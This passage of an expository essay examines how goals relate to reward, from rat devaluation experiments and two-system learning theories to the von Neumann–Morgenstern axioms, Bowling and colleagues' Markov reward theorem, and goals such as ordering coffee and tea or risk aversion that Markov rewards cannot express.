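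A rat pressing out of habit would learn to stop if pressing produced the pellets again. With a learning rate of 0.5, one press that yields a spoiled pellet (a reward of −1) lowers the value of pressing from 1 to 0, and another lowers it to −0.5. If no pellets come, the value falls from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.25, but it would fall just as fast in a rat that still liked pellets. Experimenters therefore compare rats whose pellets were spoiled with rats that still like them, and don't treat slower pressing alone as a sign of a goal.

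A learner needs more than a model to pass the test. Its model could predict only that pressing is followed by a reward of 1, without representing the pellet. Spoiling the pellets would not change that prediction. The model-based learner above passes because it represents the pellet.

In 2005 Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed that the brain can both plan with a model and look up stored values, and that it follows whichever gives the more certain estimate. This would explain why practised animals stop using a model even though it is useful. Stored values are quick to look up but take many trials to become accurate. Planning makes better use of limited experience, but each step into the future takes effort and adds error. Planning is therefore more reliable early in training, while stored values are often more reliable after long practice.

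This account also predicts that some actions will not easily become habits. Going to the food tray is only one step from eating, so planning remains easy. In the amphetamine study, the rats that no longer wanted the food kept pressing the lever during extinction but visited the tray less. Alternatively, the rats may have approached the tray because it predicted food, as Hershberger's chicks approached the bowl.

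Evidence from the brain supports the idea of two mechanisms. Dolan and Dayan review experiments in which damage to one part of a rat's striatum, a region deep in the brain, made habits appear early. Damage to a neighbouring part kept the rat's pressing goal-directed even after long training. They also discuss an older observation that rats at a junction often pause and look back and forth, as if comparing routes. Rats that did this more tended to learn better, and the behaviour declined with practice.

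### Objections to the two-system account

Psychologists have since questioned most parts of this account. *Actions and Habits* treats the two systems' effects as additive, so each press is partly goal-directed and partly habitual.

The evidence from people is mixed. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that people who had practised a task extensively kept responding for a food they no longer wanted, as rats do. But Sanne de Wit and colleagues tried to produce habits by extended practice in five experiments, published in 2018, and failed each time.

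Daw and others designed a test for people in which the two learners would make different choices. In one version, a player chooses between two spaceships, each of which flies to its own planet 70 percent of the time and to the other ship's planet otherwise. Suppose a ship makes one of its rarer flights and the player finds treasure. A model-free learner picks the same ship again, because that choice led to treasure. A model-based learner picks the other ship, because it usually goes to the planet with the treasure. Daw and colleagues found in 2011 that people's choices looked like a mixture of the two. In 2020, however, Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare reported that people with clearer instructions behaved almost entirely like model-based learners. Some of the earlier players may have been planning with a mistaken idea of how the game worked.

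In 2019, Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig questioned whether habits involve values, suggesting that an action may become habitual simply through repetition, whether or not it is rewarded. If they are right, a model-free learner is a poor description of a habit, since it still tends to select whatever action has brought the most reward.

A learner can also use a third method, which is to store how often each outcome eventually follows each action and multiply that by the outcome's current value. Researchers call the stored frequencies a successor representation. Suppose that pressing a lever opens a door to a side box with a pellet in it, and that later rewards count as much as immediate ones. The experimenter then either spoils the pellets or puts the rat straight into the side box, which is now empty.

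| Value of pressing | After training | Pellet becomes worth −1 | Rat finds the side box empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free learner | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Successor representation | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Model-based learner | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The learner with a successor representation passes the devaluation test without planning. But when the pellets disappear, it still expects pressing to lead to one, because it stored that connection as a single fact rather than as two steps. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (2026) applies the same idea to latent learning. Such a learner records where it usually goes, which could explain why a rat's later success depends on how it explored the maze.

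Abel and Ho give moving a rat's water to a new place as an example of devaluation. But moving the water changes what the rat should believe about where the water is, and the rat can be just as thirsty as before. Spoiling the water would test whether the rat acts differently when the water is worth less to it.

### Who sets the value of a pellet

The model-based learner stopped pressing because the value of a pellet changed from 1 to −1. The learner takes the values of outcomes, including this change, as given and works out how to act on them, which might suggest that it is pursuing somebody else's goal.

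The agent has an internal goal in the basic sense, because it estimates how much a pellet is worth and acts on that estimate together with what it knows about levers. But it cannot decide that something else should count as success.

In rats, at least, the value of food is partly learned. Balleine trained hungry rats to press for pellets and tested them when they were no longer hungry. They pressed less only if they had previously eaten the pellets when they weren't hungry. The others pressed as if the pellets were worth as much as before. Dickinson and Balleine call this incentive learning. They think motivation also affects pressing through cues that the animal associates with the food.

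The second route may explain an experiment that Dolan and Dayan describe. Thirsty rats pressed a lever for either water or a salt solution. The experimenters later deprived them of salt, and the rats that had worked for the salt solution pressed more than the others, even though pressing now produced nothing. They had learned that the liquid was salty before they needed salt.

A rat's reward function, the rule that sets how much each outcome is worth, comes partly from its body and partly from experience. The rat didn't choose what its body contributes, but that doesn't seem enough to disqualify a goal as its own. People don't choose what their bodies contribute either, and few would say that a thirsty person's goal of finding water belongs to evolution and not to them. A more interesting difference between rats and people is that people can take up a new goal in a moment and treat achieving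 it as a reward.

### Goals that decide what is rewarding

In a 2022 study by Samuel McDougle and colleagues, people learned by trial and error which choices to make. In some conditions, they saw unfamiliar abstract images instead of the usual points, and the experimenters told them which image to aim for. People learned from these images, which produced reward-like signals in brain circuits that use dopamine, a chemical messenger closely linked to prediction errors. Activity in the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning and self-control, appeared to help shape these signals.

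An image had value on a trial only because the person was aiming for it. Giving each image a fixed value would therefore misdescribe what people were learning from, although one can add the current goal to the state and let the reward depend on both the goal and the image.

Gaia Molinaro and Anne Collins argue that goals affect every part of such learning, including which features of a situation people notice, which actions they consider and which outcomes they treat as good. In six experiments reported in 2025, they found that people learned less well as the number of possible goals grew, but did better when a simple rule covered the goals. They proposed that people first hold a goal in working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once, and with practice compress it into a rule they can apply automatically. On this account, people can build new reward functions,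 but doing so takes effort.

The same choices can reflect poor learning or a different goal, which makes it hard to infer a goal from behaviour. In *What's the Goal?*, Migó and Treadway (2026) discuss this problem in connection with depression and anxiety. In a standard learning task, the researcher assumes that everyone wants as many points as possible, but a participant may be trying to avoid embarrassing mistakes. If that person plays cautiously, the researcher may conclude that they learn poorly from reward, when they are learning well but pursuing a different goal. Migó and Treadway also report that researchers have no agreed definition of a goal. Some treat it as a desired state, some as a reward function and some as a policy that runs for a while and then stops.

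A defender of reward can reply that people learned to adopt these goals because doing so had brought them more basic rewards. Children get praise for following instructions, and volunteers in experiments get paid. *On Having a Goal* (Ramnerö and Törneke, 2014) describes a theory of workplace goals along these lines. On this theory, if reward reliably follows when workers meet a stated goal, the statement becomes a signal that reward is available, and meeting the goal becomes rewarding in itself. Pavlov's dog came to respond to the metronome in a similar way.

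The reply may well be right that people learn to adopt goals through reward, but a person has no history of reward with an image they have never seen before. At most, they have learned a general lesson, such as that getting what the experimenter asked for brings a reward. To apply that lesson, they must keep in mind what the experimenter asked for, which means holding an internal goal.

The signal theory is also hard to reconcile with evidence from workplaces. People usually perform better when their goals are harder, even if they don't reach them. If a goal were only a signal that reward is available, a harder goal would signal that reward was less likely, so people should try less. The theory could be revised so that progress towards the goal is rewarding too, but progress is only defined relative to a goal that the person is keeping track of. Migó and Treadway describe their own proposal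 as an extension of reinforcement learning, not a replacement, which seems to fit the evidence. A person can learn from prediction errors in the usual way while their current goal determines what counts as a reward.

### Goals as descriptions of behaviour

Behaviour analysts, who follow Skinner, would object to most of this vocabulary. Ramnerö and Törneke explain that Skinner treated talk of goals as a kind of abbreviation, not as a description of a purpose that guides behaviour. He thought a man who says "I am looking for my glasses" is saying something closer to "when I have done this in the past, I have found my glasses", or that he will stop when he finds them. William Baum, a later behaviour analyst, made the goal part of the activity. On his view, walking to the city centre and walking to the beach are different activities, and we don't need to suppose that an inner picture of the beach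 causes one of them.

Ramnerö and Törneke also object to defining a goal as a mental representation of a future event. They argue that the future doesn't exist yet, so it has no properties for a mental state to copy. It is particularly hard to say what a goal like world peace would be a representation of.

They admit that the simplest behaviourist accounts don't work either. People pursue world peace, although no one has ever been rewarded by achieving it. And if a goal statement were only a signal, a manager could replace it with a random word, but few people would then call the workers' behaviour goal-directed. They propose that goal-directed behaviour is behaviour influenced by other behaviour, namely statements of goals, made aloud or silently. If someone tells a man that his glasses are in a pot of mashed potatoes, he may look there although he has never found them in such a place. He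 can do this because he has learned how words relate to one another and to things.

This definition has clear advantages for therapists and managers, since what people say is easier to observe and influence than what they mentally represent. But it can't settle whether rats have goals. Rats make no statements, so the definition excludes their lever pressing from goal-directed behaviour however they respond to spoiled pellets.

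The objection about the future is weaker than it seems, because something can be represented before it exists. An architect's drawing, for example, can represent a house that nobody has built. The rat's case is simpler, since it has eaten pellets before and only has to expect another one.

Devaluation experiments are harder to explain without an inner goal. Both groups in Adams and Dickinson's experiment had been rewarded for pressing the lever in the same way, so that training alone can't explain why they later behaved differently. A behaviour analyst can predict the difference correctly by adding the history of illness. But the rats fell ill away from the lever, so an explanation of how illness affected their pressing has to assume that something inside the rat connects pressing with those particular pellets. The two-lever experiments suggest that this connection is specific to one food.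 The connection is an inner state of the kind usually called a "goal", though it need not be a conscious image.

### What an experimenter can conclude

A rat that passes a well-controlled devaluation test has some information about the outcome that affects what it does, but it may not believe that its action causes the outcome. Hershberger's chicks might well have run less eagerly towards a bowl of food they disliked, but they would still have been running in the wrong direction. *Actions and Habits* therefore requires evidence that spoiling the food affects behaviour through the link between the act and its outcome.

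Failing the test is harder to interpret. A rat may fail because it is acting out of habit or because the treatment did not put it off the food. The amphetamine study ruled out the second possibility by showing that its rats visited the food tray less. A third possibility is that the rat, like Balleine's, needs to taste the food in its new condition before it learns that the food has lost its value. In that case it would still be pursuing a goal, but using an out-of-date value for the food.

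Researchers should also label each behaviour, rather than the whole animal, as goal-directed or habitual. Within the same few minutes, a rat can visit a tray because of what it expects to find there and press a lever out of habit. *Fractionating the all-or-nothing definition of goal-directed and habitual decision-making* recommends that researchers limit their conclusions to the manipulation they carried out. If they changed the value of the food, they should say whether the behaviour was sensitive to value and leave open how it would respond to a change in what the lever does.

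Even a perfect experiment tests only the outcome that the experimenter thought to change. If a rat was heading for the lamp above the cheese in the corridor, spoiling the cheese would not stop it. An experimenter who had considered only the cheese would probably conclude that the rat had formed a habit. To discover the mistake, they would have to suspect that the rat wanted the lamp and find a way to make the rat dislike the lamp.

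## The conditions a goal must meet to be written as a reward

A designer who knows what they want still needs to find out whether a reward can express it. Sutton's hypothesis implies that one always can, but testing this requires defining exactly what a goal is and what it takes to express one. Bowling and colleagues base their definitions on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of how a rational person chooses between gambles.

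### Goals as preferences between gambles

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a preference relation, a ranking in which, of any two options, at least one is as good as the other. The options are lotteries, which assign probabilities to finite histories of observations and actions. Following a policy in an uncertain environment produces such a lottery, so anyone who can rank lotteries can also rank policies.

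Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that ranking the histories alone doesn't settle every choice. Suppose a customer in a café likes coffee best, then tea, then water, and can choose between tea and a coin toss that yields either coffee or water. The ranking doesn't settle this choice because it doesn't show how much the customer prefers coffee to tea.

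Von Neumann and Morgenstern imposed four conditions, or axioms, on preferences between lotteries. Completeness means that, given any two lotteries, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone torn between visiting a sick friend and keeping a promise to a child may find neither better and yet deny that they are equally good, which makes their preferences incomplete. Transitivity means that someone who likes coffee at least as much as tea, and tea at least as much as water, also likes coffee at least as much as water.

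Independence requires that a preference between two lotteries stay the same when both are mixed with a third lottery in the same proportion. Suppose the kettle may be broken, in which case the customer will get water whatever they order. If they prefer coffee to tea, they should still order coffee, because the order only makes a difference when the kettle works. In symbols, A is at least as good as B exactly when $pA + (1-p)C$ is at least as good as $pB + (1-p)C$, for any lottery C and any probability p above 0 and below 1.

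Continuity requires that if tea ranks between coffee and water, then for some probability p, a gamble that gives coffee with probability p and water otherwise is exactly as good as getting tea for sure. A customer who would not accept any chance of a fatal allergic reaction, however small, to get a better drink violates this axiom.

Break-even points turn preferences into numbers. If coffee has a utility of 1 and water has a utility of 0, and the customer is indifferent between tea and a 70 percent chance of coffee with water otherwise, then tea has a utility of 0.7. The coin toss between coffee and water has an average utility of 0.5, so the customer should take the tea.

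Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose average ranks all lotteries in the same order as the preferences. The function is unique up to scale and shift. For example, utilities of 120 for coffee, 99 for tea and 50 for water represent the same preferences as utilities of 1, 0.7 and 0. A utility of 4.3 therefore means nothing by itself, as Abel and Ho observe.

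### A reward with perfect memory

These four axioms are already enough to make Sutton's hypothesis true, in a rather cheap way. Suppose the customer has exactly two drinks a day and wants coffee and tea once each, in either order. A day with one of each has a utility of 1. A day with two coffees or two teas has a utility of 0, and so does a day that isn't finished. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for each step as the change in utility that it brings:

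$$r(t;h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

Here h is the history so far, t is the latest step (an observation and an action), and h · t is the history with that step added. Tea after coffee raises the utility from 0 to 1, so it earns a reward of 1, while tea after tea earns 0. When we add up the rewards over a day, each intermediate utility is added once and subtracted once, leaving the utility of the whole day minus that of the empty history. The total reward therefore ranks days exactly as the customer does. The same method works for any goal that satisfies the four axioms.

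The reward for a cup of tea depends on everything that came before it, so whoever supplies the reward has to remember the whole history. If there are ten possible choices at each step, there are ten billion possible histories of ten steps, and each may need its own utility. Bowling and colleagues add that an agent or observer with limited resources may be unable to compute such a reward. They also doubt that it fits Sutton's description of reward as a signal the agent receives, because the agent generally could not work it out from its latest observation.

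Much of a history may be irrelevant to the goal. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, describes how to discard the irrelevant part by treating two histories as the same if they end in the same state and lead to the same preferences about what to do next. The customer then only has to remember whether they have had nothing, a coffee, a tea or both. But for other goals, infinitely many kinds of history may remain even when the environment has few states. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) similarly starts from preferences over full histories and uses them as the basis for a smaller state.

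### The fifth axiom

Bowling and colleagues then ask what more a goal must satisfy if the reward is to be Markov, that is, to depend only on the latest step. They begin by showing that preferences between lotteries can express how much better one thing is than another. Suppose A is better than B by γ times as much as C is better than D:

$$u(A) - u(B) = \gamma\,[u(C) - u(D)]$$

Moving the negative terms across gives $u(A) + \gamma u(D) = u(B) + \gamma u(C)$. Dividing by 1 + γ turns each side into the average utility of a lottery. One lottery gives A with probability 1/(1 + γ) and D otherwise, and the other gives B with that probability and C otherwise. The first difference is therefore γ times the second exactly when the customer is indifferent between these two lotteries, which we could ask them without mentioning utility.

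The new axiom, temporal γ-indifference, applies this to the effect of putting a step t in front of two lotteries A and B. For each step there must be a number γ(t), from 0 to 1, such that for every A and B

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)]$$

A step may shrink the differences in value between the futures that follow it, but it must multiply them all by the same factor, γ, and it can't reverse any of them. Suppose a coin toss decides whether someone gets a concert or a sandwich, and one of the two comes after an hour in a queue. If γ for queueing is 1, they don't mind which one they have to queue for. If γ is 0.9, queueing reduces the difference in value between the concert and the sandwich by a tenth, and does the same for any other two things they might have queued for.

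The Markov reward follows in one line. Let B be the empty history and set its utility to 0. The axiom becomes

$$u(t \cdot A) = u(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(A)$$

We can call u(t) the reward r(t), which depends only on the step t. Applying the equation repeatedly to a history of three steps gives $r(t_1) + \gamma(t_1)r(t_2) + \gamma(t_1)\gamma(t_2)r(t_3)$. This is the usual discounted return, except that the discount can differ from step to step.

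### The Markov reward theorem

Bowling and colleagues read Sutton's sentence as a set of four assumptions:

1. A goal is a preference relation on lotteries over finite histories of the agent's own observations and actions (a subjective goal).
2. One policy is at least as good as another in a given environment if and only if, from some number of steps onwards, the lottery over histories that it produces is always at least as good.
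3. Maximising reward means ranking policies by their expected sum of rewards, where the reward r(t) and the discount γ(t) both depend only on the step. One policy ranks at least as high as another if and only if, from some number of steps onwards, its expected sum is always at least as large.
4. A goal is "well thought of" as maximising reward if some r and γ rank policies just as the goal does.

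Their theorem is that a preference relation satisfies all five axioms if and only if it ranks lotteries by the average of a utility function defined by $u(\text{empty history}) = 0$ and $u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)u(h)$, for some reward r and some discount γ with values from 0 to 1. The reward is unique up to a positive scale factor, and γ is the function that appears in the fifth axiom. So under the four assumptions, the reward hypothesis holds for Markov rewards exactly when goals satisfy the five axioms.

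The preferences determine the discount, γ, so the designer doesn't choose it separately. A step with a γ of 0, such as the last move of a game, makes everything after it irrelevant. The usual single discount requires a stronger condition, that the same γ works for every step. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) calls this condition fixed discount indifference.

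Bowling and colleagues also give a procedure for building the reward from a person's preferences, provided these satisfy the axioms. The person has to compare lotteries over single steps and over steps done twice in a row. If a step has a utility of 2 when done once and 3.8 when done twice, then its reward is 2 and γ must be 0.9, since 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8.

The theorem also covers objective goals, which are the goals of a designer. The histories are then sequences of the designer's observations, and the reward depends on the latest one. A designer with a camera in the kitchen could reward a robot for leaving the stove clean even if the robot can't see the stove. The designer multiplies each reward by the product of past discounts before passing it on, so the agent only has to add up the numbers it receives. The designer therefore needs a small amount of memory to store that running product.

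### One coffee and one tea

The goal of having coffee and tea once each satisfies the first four axioms, because we defined it by a utility function. It fails the fifth. Put a coffee in front of each of the two drinks, and then a tea:

$$u(\text{coffee, tea}) - u(\text{coffee, coffee}) = 1 = \gamma(\text{coffee})\,[u(\text{tea}) - u(\text{coffee})]$$

$$u(\text{tea, tea}) - u(\text{tea, coffee}) = -1 = \gamma(\text{tea})\,[u(\text{tea}) - u(\text{coffee})]$$

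The bracket is the same in both lines, so one discount factor would have to be positive and the other negative. No values from 0 to 1 work, and changing the utility of a day with only one drink doesn't help. Tea has to be worth more than coffee after a coffee but less than coffee after a tea, and a Markov reward gives each drink a single number, whatever drink came before it.

A goal can involve more than one step and still be written as a reward. Another customer might want a coffee first and then a tea, and regard every other pair of drinks as equally bad. A reward of 0.5 for coffee and 1 for tea represents this goal if γ is 1 for coffee and 0 for tea, so that nothing after a tea counts.

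| Drinks, in order | Utility for "one of each" | Utility for "coffee, then tea" | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, tea | 1 | 1 | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 |
| Tea, coffee | 1 | 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Coffee, coffee | 0 | 0 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |
| Tea, tea | 0 | 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 |

The returns rank the four possible days exactly as the second customer does. Insisting on an order makes the goal easier to express, even though it sounds like an extra demand.

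A goal that fails the fifth axiom may still have a Markov reward that works in a particular environment, as Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) acknowledge in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* about tasks in known and fixed environments. If the café serves only coffee before noon, for example, the first customer can choose only what to have in the afternoon, and a reward of 1 for tea gets every comparison right. The theorem concerns preferences over all histories, including those that the café's menu rules out.

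If the café serves both drinks all day, the designer can record the first drink in the state, a technique called state augmentation. "Tea after coffee" and "tea after tea" are then different steps, with rewards of 1 and 0. The reward still depends on history, as in the earlier example, but the state includes only the part of the history that affects the reward. Bowling and colleagues suggest that a variant of their fifth axiom could cover such cases, since a designer's observations can include this record.

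### Two earlier versions

Pitis asked in 2019 whether rational preferences must have a fixed discount, and answered with an example. A walker follows a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths, and can jump down one path at a time but can't climb back. Staying on the high path has a utility of 50, the middle path 0 and the low path 100. From the middle path, jumping at once has a utility of 80, and waiting one step first has a utility of 70. From the high path, jumping twice in a row has a utility of 70, and waiting one step first has a utility of 60.

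These preferences don't look irrational. Suppose, though, that γ is fixed at 0.9. For waiting on the middle path to be worth 70, the reward for each step along it must be 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2. The reward for each step along the high path must be 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3. Staying on the middle path forever is then worth −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20, and staying on the high path forever is worth −30, which reverses the walker's preference for the high path. Pitis shows that the same reversal happens with any fixed discount below 1. If the discount can vary, a reward of 25 and a γ of 0.5 on the high path give the right values both for waiting there (25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60) and for staying forever (25/(1 − 0.5) = 50).

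Pitis proves that for any fixed discount factor γ below 1, there is a reward that matches the true preferences about which policy is best and how good it is. The errors concern the other policies, and they matter in practice because an agent facing a hard problem may never find the best policy and will then have to choose among inferior ones.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reached a similar equation from a single extra axiom, memorylessness, which is simpler to interpret than Bowling and colleagues' axiom. It requires that the ranking of possible futures not depend on how the present state was reached. The coffee-and-tea goal fails this requirement because the better second drink depends on the first. To get an undiscounted sum of rewards, they need a stronger axiom, additivity, under which one can improve each part of a history separately and ignore the parts that are already fixed.

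| | What people rank | Condition added to the four axioms | Factor on later rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitis | A starting state together with a policy | Three more axioms, and no dependence on the past | Any positive number, if the distant future eventually counts for little |
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Sequences of states and actions | Memorylessness | Any positive number |
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Sequences of states and actions | Additivity | 1 |
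| Bowling and colleagues | Sequences of observations and actions | Temporal γ-indifference | From 0 to 1 |

The upper limit of 1 excludes some reasonable goals. Someone who has skipped breakfast may care twice as much about the difference between a good lunch and a bad one, which calls for a factor of 2. Older arguments for the limit relied on repeating such a step forever, which makes the utilities grow without bound. Pitis replies that some sequences can never happen, and that a chess player needn't have a view about making the same opening move forever. Bowling and colleagues report that without the limit, their axiom is equivalent to memorylessness.

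That equivalence fails when the factor is 0. The customer who wants coffee and then tea cares what follows a coffee but not what follows a tea. This violates memorylessness, even though the reward in the table above expresses the goal exactly. In 2025, Shakerinava and colleagues corrected the axiom to allow for terminal events, after which all futures are equally good.

### What the definition of a goal already decides

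A critic could object that treating goals as preferences between lotteries already assumes much of what Sutton needs. But Bowling and colleagues worry that a goal defined as a policy already contains its own solution, and defining goals that way would also make a suitable reward easy to find. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show that if the goal is a particular deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, a reward of 1 for following it and −1 for departing from it will always work. A full preference relation is much more demanding because it also compares any two policies that fall short.

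Bowling and colleagues also answer the objection that people's choices often violate the four axioms, as many psychology experiments have shown. They reply that stating a goal is different from pursuing it well. This reply works for someone who wants to save money but judges risks badly. It is less convincing for someone whose considered aims are incomplete, or who wants to limit risk for its own sake, because such a person may be stating their goal accurately.

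The assumptions exclude some goals before any axiom applies. Suppose one night guard would raise the alarm in a fire and another would ignore it, but the building can't catch fire. The two guards produce the same lottery over histories, so they are equally good under the second assumption. An owner who cares what the guard would have done has a preference that this definition excludes. In 2021, David Abel and others used a case with this structure as an example of something reward can't express. Bowling and colleagues instead say it isn't a preference about outcomes. If there is any chance of a fire, the lotteries differ and a reward can distinguish between the guards, so this exclusion seems fairly harmless.

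Defining subjective goals over the agent's own experience creates a more serious exclusion. A robot might want its owner to be happy, and not merely to look happy. If it can never detect the difference, both cases give it the same history, so it has to rank them equally. Abel and Ho argue that because the agent only has access to a stream of observations, what it wants must show in how it influences those observations. This is a good argument that the robot can't act on a difference it will never detect, but it doesn't show that the robot can't have a goal that concerns the difference. Parents, for example, can want their children to be happy after the parents have died.

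The robot could instead rank histories by how likely they make it that the owner is happy. But that ranking would depend on the robot's beliefs about people, and Bowling and colleagues wanted to keep facts about the environment out of the goal. Their version for designers allows a wider range of observations, since a designer may know things the robot doesn't, but the designer's goal still concerns only what the designer observes.

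People usually state goals less fully than any of these theorems require. A customer who says "one of each, please" hasn't said how two coffees compare with two teas, or what gamble they would accept to avoid either. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest that we can usually fill in the missing preferences, and in more than one way, so a designer can look for a version that satisfies the axioms. No version will work for this customer, because the argument against the coffee-and-tea goal needs only the preference they stated, that one of each is better than two the same.

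## Goals that a simple reward function cannot state

The customer who wants one coffee and one tea has a sensible goal that no Markov reward can express. Researchers have described many other goals with this problem. In some cases, including the two drinks, the designer can solve it by adding memory to the state, which is called state augmentation. This can help with a goal that breaks only the fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues added to von Neumann and Morgenstern's four. It can't fully repair a goal that breaks one of the original four, because such a goal has no utility function from which to build a reward.

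### Different music in each room

A pianist plays in a café's dining room one evening and in its bar the next, and in each room she plays either jazz or folk. The owner wants different music in the two rooms but doesn't mind which room gets the jazz.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues imagine that Alice has a task in mind and that Bob will maximise whatever reward she gives him. Alice can define the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. The rankings may be partial, so she needn't compare every pair. For each kind of definition, they find tasks that no Markov reward can express.

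The café owner has a set of two acceptable policies, jazz then folk (JF) and folk then jazz (FJ), where the dining room comes first. Let $d_J$ and $d_F$ be the rewards for jazz and folk in the dining room, and $b_J$ and $b_F$ the rewards in the bar. The pianist starts in the dining room and returns every second evening, so the value of JF is $(d_J + \gamma b_F)/(1-\gamma^2)$, and the other values have the same form. Adding them in pairs gives

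$$V_{JF} + V_{FJ} = \frac{d_J + d_F + \gamma b_J + \gamma b_F}{1-\gamma^2} = V_{JJ} + V_{FF}$$

If both acceptable policies scored higher than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right, which no choice of rewards can achieve. Abel and colleagues add that changing the discount or how one state leads to the next doesn't help.

The same equation shows that whether a reward can express a set of acceptable policies depends on how strictly "express" is defined. Suppose the owner objects only to folk in both rooms. If the other three policies have to tie for best, the equation forces the fourth to tie with them. But if each acceptable policy only has to earn more reward than the unacceptable one, the owner can reward jazz more than folk in each room.

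An owner who doesn't mind which room gets the jazz could also pick one arrangement and reward that. A reward of 1 for jazz in the dining room and 1 for folk in the bar makes JF the best policy. But it ranks FJ, which is equally acceptable, last, below jazz in both rooms. That would matter if the pianist had not yet learned the best policy.

The preference breaks the fifth axiom, because if the pianist played jazz in the dining room, folk is better than jazz in the bar, but if the pianist played folk in the dining room, folk is worse. If the state includes a memory of what the pianist played the previous evening, a reward of 1 for playing something different expresses the goal exactly. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning (2023)* uses a similar pair of alternating states to show that reward machines and temporal logic can also express rankings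 that Markov rewards cannot.

Abel and colleagues' other counterexample, like the example of the night guards in a building that can't catch fire, depends on what Bob would do in a state he never reaches. It therefore violates one of Bowling and colleagues' assumptions rather than one of their axioms. Adding memory can't solve the problem, because the acceptable and unacceptable policies produce the same history.

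### Finding a reward or showing that none exists

For a known environment with finitely many states and actions, Abel and colleagues give algorithms that find a suitable reward or report that none exists. A policy's value is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards. Each weight is the expected number of times the policy takes a certain action in a certain state, with later times discounted. Requiring one policy to beat another therefore gives a linear inequality, and linear programming is a standard way to solve many such inequalities at once.

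The algorithm for sets of acceptable policies doesn't have to compare every pair of policies. With four states and three actions there are 81 deterministic policies, but a designer who accepts only one of them has to compare it with just the 8 that differ from it in a single state. If it beats those 8, it must be the best of all 81, because any policy that isn't optimal can be improved by changing its action in a single state.

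The method runs quickly, but it only works if Alice can use any number as a reward. If she may use only 0 and 1, finding rewards that satisfy a ranking of policies becomes NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. She also needs to know which environment Bob will work in, because some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

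Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments. In nearly all of these environments, some of the sets had no suitable reward. Sets with less similar policies tended to be harder to express. The experiment shows that the counterexamples aren't rare, but it doesn't measure how often reward fails to express the goals people have, because people seldom accept a random collection of policies.

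Another experiment in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* used a small grid with a goal square and a fire. The agent had a 0.35 chance of slipping sideways at each step. Alice accepted only two extremely cautious policies, which never headed towards the fire from a neighbouring square and relied on slips to make progress. A Q-learning agent quickly learned one of these from a reward the algorithm had designed. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, the agent learned a policy that was close to the two Alice accepted but matched neither.

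### Risk

A busker earns either 0 or 1 in the morning, with equal probability, and can choose to earn 0 or 1 in the afternoon. She wants a high income but dislikes uncertainty, so she scores each plan by its mean income minus λ times the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to test whether reward can express risk aversion.

| Afternoon choice | Day's total | Mean | Variance | Score at λ = 3 |
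|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Opposite of the morning | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Same as the morning | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

"Always 1" scores 1.5 − 0.25λ, so when λ is above 2, her best policy is to choose the opposite of what she got in the morning. A policy that ignores the morning can't do this. Bowling and colleagues say that the goal breaks the fifth axiom and that adding the earlier reward to the state solves the problem. In this example, it does give her the right best policy, because once the state includes the morning's income, a reward of 1 for choosing the opposite is enough.

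But the goal also violates independence. At λ = 3, a sure 1 scores 1 and beats an even chance of 1 or 2, which scores 0.75. Independence requires this ranking to stay the same when each option is mixed equally with a sure 2, but it reverses. The sure 1 becomes an even chance of 1 or 2, which scores 0.75, while the gamble becomes a one-quarter chance of 1 and a three-quarter chance of 2, which scores 1.75 − 3 × 0.1875 ≈ 1.19.

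As a result, what she should do in the afternoon depends on how the morning might have gone. If her chance of earning 1 in the morning had been three-quarters, "always 1" would score 1.19 and be her best plan. So after earning 1, she should turn down another 1 if the morning's odds were even, but take it if they were three in four. She can't tell which to do from a record of what she earned. Her caution is also odd, since at even odds she turns down a gamble that pays at least 1 in favour of a sure 1.

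Economists more often describe caution with a utility function that flattens out as income rises. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) gives the example of choosing between $900,000 for certain and an even chance of $2,000,000. Most people would take the certain sum, because the second million would do them less good than the first. This kind of caution satisfies the four axioms, since it still maximises average utility.

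Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward usually can't express risk aversion. If the discount factor γ is fixed at 0.5 or more, and two Markov rewards rank all possible infinite trajectories in the same order, then one return is the other multiplied by a constant and shifted. So no Markov reward can have a return that is, say, the square root or logarithm of another's.

The fixed discount matters here. Suppose rewards are never negative, later rewards count in full, and a person's utility for a total G is $1 - e^{-\alpha G}$, where α > 0 measures their caution. Putting a step with reward r in front gives

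$$1 - e^{-\alpha(r+G)} = \left(1 - e^{-\alpha r}\right) + e^{-\alpha r}\left(1 - e^{-\alpha G}\right)$$

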